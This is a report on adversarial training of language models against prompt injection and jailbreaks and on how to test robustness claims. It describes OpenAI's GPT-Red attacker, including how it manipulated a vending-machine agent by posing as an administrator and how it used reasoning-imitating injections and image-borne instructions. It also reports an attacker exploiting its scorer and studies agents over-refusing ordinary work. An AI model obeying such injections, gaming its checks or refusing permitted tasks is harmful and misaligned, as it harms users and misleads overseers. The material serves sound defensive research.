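In one test, OpenAI trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then replayed the attacks it found for each defender against the other eight. Many of the attacks didn't transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adjust to its opponent. The test doesn't directly measure how many different techniques the attacker used, which the PIAtlas list would.

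OpenAI also varied the tasks, adapting them from the ordinary ones it uses to train its models, including web research, email, calendars, coding and the use of websites through screenshots. When the company adds a new kind of task to that training, it can therefore build attacks into it. For image tasks, GPT-Red used an image generator to put instructions into pictures such as a scanned receipt.

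An attacker trained by RL will cheat if that earns a reward, so OpenAI restricted what GPT-Red could change. It could edit one tool response or a small number of ordinary files, but not a file containing the user's standing instructions. Some tasks also limited the attack's length or required it to match the format of a real tool response. Programs and language models checked these limits, and an attack that broke them earned zero reward. If GPT-Red replaced an image the user needed, the new image had to keep the facts required for the task so that the defender could still earn its reward.

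Jailbreaks needed two more checks. The first rejected requests that already contained the forbidden material and asked only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would tell the user nothing new. The second rejected messages that didn't look like a plausible conversation.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much compute as the RL stage of a recent GPT-5-series product. OpenAI says this makes it the largest published RL run devoted to safety. Some of the training used ordinary tasks to preserve skills such as coding and following instructions.

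The resulting attacker did much better than people in one test. OpenAI recreated the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's post on *GPT-Red*, the attacker found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. The scenarios were fixed in advance, so the test didn't measure a person's ability to think of a new place to attack.

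GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and persuaded the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally because of these abilities.

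### What training on GPT-Red's attacks did for GPT-5.6

After finishing GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write injections for the RL training of GPT-5.6, which also included many other tasks. OpenAI had already trained earlier models on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the company's post.

The tests of GPT-5.6 differ in how closely they resemble its training data. In the table, robustness is the share of attacks the model resisted.

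| Test | Relation to training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's stronger attacks | Training used the weaker half; this test used the stronger half | Robustness above 50% on every held-out set in the first three rows, and up to 89% |
| New datasets | One dataset held out from each domain, such as web search | As above |
| Agentic coding | Whole domain held out | As above |
| Contest scenarios, attacked afresh by GPT-Red | New scenarios, same attacker | ASR below 4%, averaged over attempts |
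| Contest attacks written by people | New scenarios and attackers, but attacks fixed in advance | No genuine successes |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | Written by a related attacker | Robustness of 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first three rows show the hardest tests. OpenAI chose attacks that had often worked on another model, and GPT-5.6 had been trained only on weaker ones. Its robustness rose during training, so learning from weak attacks helped against strong ones. But a score just above 50% would mean that nearly half the attacks in that set succeeded. Some of those apparent successes may be labelling or grading errors, which OpenAI says prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests.

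The contest result is better, but it is an average over attempts, so a persistent attacker would succeed more often. The attacks written by people are the best check on whether the training works against attackers other than GPT-Red, but they were written for older models, and the contestants could not adapt to GPT-5.6.

The biggest improvement was against injections that imitate a model's private reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red found this attack, which could make a model treat the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, although OpenAI had trained it to follow the instruction hierarchy, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models are several generations apart, so other changes may account for part of the difference. The test attacks also came from one of the attacker models OpenAI trained, so they may resemble those used in training.

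OpenAI also reports in its post that GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It tested ordinary skills and over-refusal too, and reports no loss of ordinary capability, but the post gives no figures for either test.

OpenAI says that robustness is far from solved and that GPT-Red has had less training in attacks using images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks. The good results for injections therefore don't show that GPT-5.6 resists jailbreaks equally well.

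Results for the next generation show a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks. OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The model failed on about one direct attack in 10,000 and one indirect attack in 35. The two tests use different attacks, so part of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. Still, an agent that reads thousands of outside documents has many chances to encounter an attack that works.

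### Anthropic: detailed results, little about training

Anthropic says it uses RL to make Claude resist injections, but it hasn't published a procedure as detailed as Google's or OpenAI's. Its main public evidence is in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. These describe training only in general terms, and the descriptions change little from one model to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training section of the November card and earlier ones in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

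VentureBeat describes Anthropic's tests of repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

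Those figures also show that repeated attempts aren't independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual rate was lower, which suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was repeatedly vulnerable to others.

Claude Opus 5, released in July, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser. This doesn't establish that the risk is zero, because even if the scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

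Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

According to the card, however, Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of coding and computer use without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work and with tasks that could serve either good or bad ends. Training a model to refuse fewer legitimate requests can also make it refuse fewer malicious ones, though the card's results don't establish that this was the cause.

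In longer conversations, the model handled the topic of biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. A company that measured safety only with injection tests could miss these declines, because the harmful requests in these conversations come from the user.

Pasted text is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists the handling of pasted text in user messages among the behaviours that differ from Opus 5. Such text comes with the user's authority, but someone else may have written it. A user may want the model to follow the instructions in a pasted recipe, but not necessarily those in an email pasted in for a summary.

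Safeguards outside the model make it even harder to judge the effect of training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable blocks an attack that succeeds against Mythos, the difference comes from those safeguards and doesn't measure how well Anthropic trained the shared model.

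### What the companies don't disclose

None of the three companies has said how many adversarial examples went into a current flagship model or what share of its post-training they made up. Google describes how it built its fine-tuning set but doesn't say how large the set is, and it says little about its reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes GPT-Red's compute only by comparison with other runs. Anthropic hasn't given a comparable account of where its training attacks come from or how it rewards the model.

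They also haven't published the most useful comparison, between a flagship model and an otherwise identical one trained without the attacks, though OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5-Mini. Outsiders can only compare successive releases of the larger models, which also differ in general ability, other training and sometimes safeguards.

Outsiders also cannot rank the companies by their published attack success rates, because they measure different things. Google's 53.6% is how often one optimised text succeeded in stealing a passport number by email across many conversations. OpenAI's figure of under 4% averages GPT-Red's attempts in recreated contest scenarios, and Anthropic's 2.0% counts success within 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test. A fair ranking would require the same attackers to try the same tasks on all three companies' models, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards.

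## Testing whether the model became more robust

Developers who train a model on attacks usually report that the attack success rate (ASR) fell. That figure means little unless the reader knows who attacked the model, how many tries they had, which tasks they targeted, and who judged whether each attack worked.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test, which runs a fixed set of attacks, takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it overstates how robust a defence is. The attacks were written to beat earlier models, and the developer may have trained on similar ones. The test also doesn't adapt when an attack fails, whereas a real attacker will try something else.

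Even a model with no added defence can pass a static test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that AgentDojo's standard attack template never worked against GPT-5 Mini, but an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Each attack was a loop of proposing text, scoring the result, and keeping and revising the best attempts. The researchers ran this loop with gradients, reinforcement learning (RL), a genetic search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, and human attackers. More than 500 people took part in the human attacks, through a contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to beat it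 and checked the successes by hand.

Three of the 12 defences work by training the model. The Meta-SecAlign paper reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the genetic search reached 96%. An RL attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, and another reached an ASR of 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks.

Meta-SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two isolates the effect of its training. The training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search's only from 100% to 96%. Successful searches did take longer, with a median of 37 tries instead of 14. Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, saw the same pattern when they applied Meta-SecAlign's training to the newer Qwen3.6 27B. The fixed attack's success rate fell from 26.9% to 2.2%, but the search's only from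 81.3% to 78.8%.

Seven of the other defences add instructions, filters or checks around a model. The table gives Nasr and colleagues' results for these defences with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74.2% |
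| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 73.2% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72.2% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39.2% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 58.8% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39.2% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a dummy request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 57.7% |

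The last two defences also failed. RPO optimises a prompt to protect against jailbreaks, but 98% of an RL attacker's attempts got past it. Data Sentinel checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key. It failed in every case, although its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

Knowing how a defence works helps the attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the attack search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. An off-the-shelf attack program isn't built with knowledge of a new defence, so a developer who tests with one hasn't run a fully adaptive test, even if the program revises its attempts.

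People as a group did better than the search. In 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 tries. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

Later results show that a model can resist attacks much better than these did. Chen and colleagues list ASRs for the same kind of search, again with up to 800 tries. The ASR was 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.2, but only 11.3% for GPT-5.5 and 8.8% for their own SecPO model. They also released a cheaper version of the search that costs less than $200 to run on all 80 test cases, so cost is no longer a good reason to skip an adaptive test.

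### How many attempts the attacker gets

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a planted calendar entry makes an assistant write its summary in rhyme once in 1,000 tries. If a test allows one attempt, the attack will almost certainly fail. With 800 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.999^{800}$, or about 55%. A developer could truthfully report a success rate of either 0.1% or 55% for the same model, depending on how many attempts the test allows.

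Real attempts aren't independent, partly because tasks differ. Suppose an attack works one time in ten on one task and never works on 99 others. The average success rate per attempt is again 0.1%, but 800 attempts on each task will succeed only on that one task, giving an ASR of 1% instead of 55%. Similar attempts also tend to fail together. For both reasons, putting an average rate into the formula usually overstates the risk from many attempts. This is why attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded less often over 200 attempts than its single-attempt rate implied.

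Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure may do much better on the 800th attempt than on the first. A rate based on first attempts can therefore be too low. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark with 21 scenarios, attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on their first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Learning may not explain all of the rise, since a constant 1% chance per round would give a 14% chance of success over 15 rounds.

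Testing hundreds of attempts per task is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own success rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. From the ASR after $n$ attempts, they estimate the ASR after $N$ attempts as

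$$1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fitted parameter $\alpha$ is small when many requests almost never succeed. If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the formula predicts 76% after 1,000 attempts when $\alpha$ is 0.4, but only 52% when it is 0.1. In tests of the formula, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

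The formula doesn't fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that one group of requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a long tail rarely succeeded and many requests in it never did in 100 attempts. The fitted curve didn't match even the measured results, so the paper draws no conclusion beyond 100 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes the shape of the curve and proposes a different distribution of success rates. Until researchers settle this, a measured ASR at the stated number of attempts is better evidence than a prediction.

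Two tests are comparable only if they allow the same number of attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' jailbreak tests, an attack that makes small changes to the text was less successful than another attack at first but overtook it by the 15th attempt.

### How much 40 tasks can show

Adaptive tests are often small. *PIPETTE* used 40 pairs of user and attacker tasks for its comparisons. The next table shows the 95% confidence intervals for a test of that size.

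| Successful attacks | ASR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 2 of 40 | 5% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| 6 of 40 | 15% | 5.7% to 29.8% |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 33.8% to 66.2% |

With 40 tasks, defences with ASRs of 5% and 15% differ by only four tasks, and their intervals overlap widely. With 1,024 tasks, as in SecPO's main tests, an ASR of 5% would have an interval of roughly 3.7% to 6.5%. Large differences can still show up in small samples. In one scenario from *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 (interval 36% to 80%) and 7% of the time on GPT-5.4 (interval 1% to 30%).

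These intervals assume that the tasks are independent, but often they aren't. Chen and colleagues' 80 AgentDojo pairs combine only 16 user tasks with 14 attacker tasks. If a model is weak against one attacker task, it may fail several pairs for the same reason, so the true uncertainty is larger than if the 80 pairs were independent.

Nasr and colleagues also found that repeated runs of their search gave quite different results, and they expected several independent runs to find more successful attacks than one. If a developer runs the search once and finds no successful attack, the model may still be vulnerable.

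### What to keep out of training

A test can't show that robustness carries over to new attacks if the model trained on the same material. Developers need to hold out three things:

- **Tasks.** If the model trained on calendar summaries, the test should include other requests, so that a good score can't come from memorised answers.
- **Attack methods.** New text from the attack program used in training may still rely on the techniques the model has already seen.
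- **Whole domains.** A model that trained on email may not recognise an instruction planted in a code repository. OpenAI kept agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's injection training for this reason.

Chen and colleagues held out all three when they tested SecPO. They also trained a new RL attacker against each model, so the attacker could adapt to that model's weaknesses. The two search programs in their tests work much like PAIR, the one they used in training, so the RL attacker is the better test of whether robustness carries over to new methods.

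The test that differed most from training used instructions written on images, while the training attacks were all text. With up to 1,600 attempts, the attacks succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6 27B and never against the SecPO version.

An attack method stops being held out once developers use it to choose between versions of a model, because they may keep the version that happens to resist it best. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own attacks as a target. A careful developer chooses the final version with one set of attacks and reports results on another.

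### Whether the model still does its job

A model can have a low ASR because it does very little. PIGuard had the lowest adaptive ASR in the Gemini 2.5 Pro table, but with it the agent completed only 39.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 74.2%. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) found that some small open models gave no answer to certain attacks. The study counted these non-responses as safe but recorded them as a separate kind of failure.

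Developers need to report both benign utility, which is the share of user tasks the model completes when there is no attack, and the share it completes under attack. A model can have high benign utility but complete few tasks under attack, for instance because it gives up when it sees something suspicious.

It also helps to report, for each attacked run, whether the agent did only the user's task, only the attacker's, both or neither. Separate averages for the two tasks can't distinguish an agent that often does both in the same run from one that does the user's task in some runs and the attacker's in others.

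### Errors in judging success

Many tests use a simple program to decide whether an attack worked. In SEP, a benchmark used to test SecPO, each planted instruction has a word that should appear in the answer only if the model obeyed. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 answers by hand and found that checking for the word had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks. Often the word was part of a longer one, such as "cat" in "indicate". They adopted a stricter rule that also required three language models, voting three times each, to agree unanimously that the model had obeyed. This rule made no errors on the same answers.

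Errors like these matter more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and a test counts a task as broken if the judge flags any of 800 attempts. If the errors are independent, the judge will almost certainly flag at least one, so a model that never failed would have an ASR close to 100%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected several attacks' scores for this kind of error. In one comparison, the correction moved an attack that simply takes many samples from the highest success rate to the lowest.

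Language models that act as judges can also miss successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for this task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

Gao recommends correcting the ASR for the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. That share depends on the model. When a hardened model gives very few harmful answers, most of the answers the judge flags can be false alarms, even if the same judge did well on a weaker model. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the hardened model's own answers by hand.

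An attacking program can also learn to exploit the scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an RL attacker that could choose the target phrase learned to repeat it many times. This made the model more likely to echo the phrase, so the attacker could score well without showing anything about the defence.

The choice of judge can change which model looks safest. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent the same 250 jailbreak prompts to seven older open models and scored the answers in three ways. In one, a language model labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. In another, a simple rule counted every answer as a successful jailbreak unless it contained a listed refusal phrase or was very short.

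| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B ranks second, first or last, depending on the column. It did poorly under the simple rule largely because the list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so the rule counted refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. At least 49 of Llama's 102 apparent failures were such refusals. The results in the other two columns are also uncertain, because the researchers hadn't yet checked the language model's labels against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much less harm than those labels indicated.

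*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a similar reversal in an earlier study of two Claude models. The attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored with a fixed rule, but 64% and 36% when scored by a ChatGPT judge.

### Results of a large public contest

Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest in which people attacked 13 models from 2025 with indirect prompt injections, and it shows how much these choices affect a result.

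Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of attempts. But over about 12,000 attempts, entrants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted, or 35%. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, and at least once in all 37 scenarios. For an agent with one especially damaging ability, such as sending payments, the share of scenarios broken is more useful than the success rate per attempt. Successful attacks also kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so there was no sign that entrants were running out of attacks.

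The rates per attempt may be slightly low because entrants could look at an answer before deciding whether to submit it. They submitted about 68,000 of the 272,000 attempts, and the organisers counted the rest as failures without judging them.

Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time when agents called tools, 3.1% when they used a computer through its screen, and 2.5% when they wrote code. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and suggest that the scenarios may therefore have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, results from one kind of task are weak evidence of robustness on another. General ability, measured by scores on hard science questions, had only a weak and statistically insignificant link to robustness.

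The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A static test built from attacks on a weak model can therefore make a strong one look almost invulnerable. Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had broken, so one trial per attack is not enough for a reliable score.

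### Checklist for a claim of robustness

- Did the attackers know about the defence and revise their attacks against this exact model?
- How many attempts did they have per task, and what share of tasks did they break at least once?
- How many separate tasks did the test include, and how wide is the confidence interval?
- Which tasks, attack methods and domains did the developer keep out of training and model selection?
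- How well does the model do ordinary work, both with and without an attack?
- Who judged success, and did anyone check a sample of this model's answers by hand?
- What were the results for the same model without the training, under the same attacks and safeguards?

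## Costs and failures of adversarial training

A model can resist every attack in a robustness test and still be less useful than before, or unsafe in a way the test didn't cover. It may refuse harmless requests. It may recognise the attacks it trained on by their wording and miss new ones. It may also keep a fault that appears only on inputs nobody tested.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

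Models learn to over-refuse from patterns in their training data. Suppose a developer pairs 1,000 requests with refusals and 1,000 with helpful answers, and the word "kill" appears in 950 of the refused requests and 10 of the answered ones. About 99% of the requests containing the word are refused, so the model can greatly reduce its loss by deciding whether to refuse based on the word alone. Learning to tell whether the user wants to hurt someone or close a frozen program would reduce the loss only slightly more.

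*Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models by Cui and colleagues, in which models with higher safety scores also tended to have higher over-refusal rates (rank correlation 0.89).

Adversarial training can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B complied with 66.0% of them before adversarial training, 46.4% after CAT, which trains on altered embeddings, and 44.4% after latent adversarial training. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points in both cases, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the drop in compliance.

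### Refusal rates in August 2026

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to six commercial models and counted an answer as a refusal only if two judging models from other companies agreed. The table shows the share of prompts refused in four of the benchmarks. The first three contain harmless prompts, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

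| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including Anthropic's filter | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
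| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

XSTest, the oldest of the three sets of harmless prompts, is no longer very informative about these models. They still refuse 15% to 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set.

A separate filter causes most of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. It stops 17.4% of the prompts before or while the model answers, which accounts for 73.7% of all refusals. Changing the model's training wouldn't remove those. The table leaves out 146 prompts to GPT-5.6 Sol that filters blocked across the whole collection, so some of Sol's true refusal rates are higher.

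The trade-off between safety and over-refusal varies between models. Opus 5 with its filter and GPT-5 Mini both refuse about 94% of the harmful prompts, but Opus 5 refuses 28.7% of the FalseReject prompts, compared with 36.7% for GPT-5 Mini.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Across all prompts, a search for refusal phrases at the start of a response gives GPT-5 Mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. The same search gives Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges, because Opus 5's refusals are more conversational. The judges may overcount refusals slightly. When Jordan checked 100 responses by hand, most disagreements were over responses that the judges had counted as refusals and Jordan had counted as answers.

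These benchmarks also define over-refusal narrowly. *Blind Refusal* studies requests for help getting around rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed without authority. Such requests involve breaking a rule, so a test of safe prompts leaves them out, even though refusing them may be wrong.

### Agents that refuse ordinary work

An agent often has to let outside information change what it does next. In one task from the AgentDyn benchmark, a user asks an agent to look up the rating of some shoes bought that day and, if the rating is below 4.0, buy a different pair for no more than $100. The agent can't do this if it distrusts everything the shop's website returns.

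Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for an undefended Qwen3.6 27B, a much smaller model. After inspecting the runs, they concluded that excessive refusals contributed substantially to Opus 5's low score, but they don't report how many there were. The differences are also small in absolute terms, since the benchmark has only 60 tasks and Opus 5 completed eight fewer than GPT-5.5 and one fewer than Qwen. Still, a model known for resisting injections should do much better than a small undefended one on tasks without attacks.

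Some older defences did far more damage. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) examined the first action that agents took on 97 AgentDojo tasks. The agents had received only their instructions and the user's request by then, so no outside text could have triggered the defence.

| Model | Valid action | Refusal | Malformed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| With StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% |
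| With SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% |

The software treated a failed action as an error and let the agent retry, up to a limit of ten steps. The StruQ agent usually recovered, but the SecAlign agent ran out of steps on 36.1% of tasks, compared with 13.4% for the original model. With Mistral 7B, SecAlign raised that share from 49.5% to 99.0%.

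The damage from defence training seems to come from particular training recipes, as did the loss of utility when PIPETTE's developers trained a Llama agent with SFT. Li and Zhao conclude more broadly that defence training breaks agents, but in their own results Meta-SecAlign nearly matched the undefended model, although the comparison is imperfect because the two started from different versions of Llama. SecPO is stronger evidence against their conclusion, since Qwen3.6 27B completed 89.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before SecPO training and 90.7% after.

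### Reducing over-refusal

Developers usually remedy this by adding contrasting harmless requests to the safety demonstrations. In the example with the word "kill", 940 more harmless requests containing the word would make it equally common in harmful and harmless requests. The model would then have to use the rest of the request to tell the two apart.

Training a model to answer harmless prompts that look harmful works on prompts like those in the training data. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, scored 67.2% on XSTest in Hu and colleagues' tests, slightly above the original Llama 3 8B, while all the adversarially trained versions scored below 50%. But Circuit Breakers was trained on XSTest, so the score doesn't show whether it would also answer unfamiliar requests. The gap between XSTest and the newer FalseReject in Jordan's results gives some reason to doubt that it would. Developers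 may have fixed the kinds of phrasing they knew about, although the FalseReject prompts may also be harder.

A second remedy penalises the model when its answers to ordinary requests move away from those of the original model. Hu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty kept the model more helpful but made it easier to attack.

Developers can also train a model to give a partial answer, as in the cleaning-cupboard demonstration. In RL, rewarding helpfulness only in safe answers would have a similar effect, because a refusal would get little reward and a harmful answer would get none.

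One of Jordan's experiments suggests that models can already give partial answers. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or a script, that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. This shows that models refused the original requests because of what they would have handed over, and seldom because of the topic. It doesn't show how well training for partial answers works, since the user had to change the question.

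### Learning what attacks look like

A model that refuses requests because they contain the word "kill" has learned to react to the word rather than the user's intent. A model can make the same mistake with prompt injections, rejecting harmless text that resembles the attacks it was trained on and obeying attacks that look different.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether training on the instruction hierarchy teaches a model to tell who is speaking. They gave GPT-3.5 a system prompt that listed conditions for refusing a request, then added an order to ignore those conditions, either in the user's message or in the system prompt itself. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the order was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, because it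 had learned to reject that kind of sentence regardless of who wrote it.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the result could have other causes, so the researchers ran a more controlled experiment with Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read either as material to work on or as a new request. In one example, the system prompt asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct answer is "Hypothetical". Because the training data contained no attacks, the model couldn't do well by memorising them.

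After training, the model resisted 33% to 90% of attacks, depending on the type, up from 10% or less. But when the researchers swapped the system and user text, its answers hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions to follow wherever they appeared. After they added swapped examples to the training data, resistance to one type of attack rose from 33% to 72%, and to another from 33% to 96%.

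The model used another shortcut, giving authority to whatever came closest to the start of the text. Putting a general sentence such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction cut the model's success rate in a password-checking task from 100% to below 50%. Adding blank tokens had a similar effect, as did changing only the position numbers, which tell the model where each token stands.

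More examples reduced this problem as well, but the researchers expect any dataset to contain further shortcuts, so they prefer to make the roles easier to tell apart. If the system text ends at position 8, the user's text would normally start at position 9. They start it much later instead, so that every token's position indicates its role. They report that this substantially improved the model's ability to separate system text from user text.

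Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested how a question's position affects refusal by putting two harmless questions in one prompt. The table shows how often models refused each question when both came from MMLU.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| With StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
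| With SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| With StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| With SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In the training data for such defences, the injected instruction often comes late in the prompt, so a second question looks like an attack to the trained model. Ignoring that question would be correct if it came from a web page, but in this test both questions belonged to the same request. Li and colleagues didn't include Meta-SecAlign in the test. Its training data places injections at random positions, which is meant to stop the model from learning to treat late instructions as attacks.

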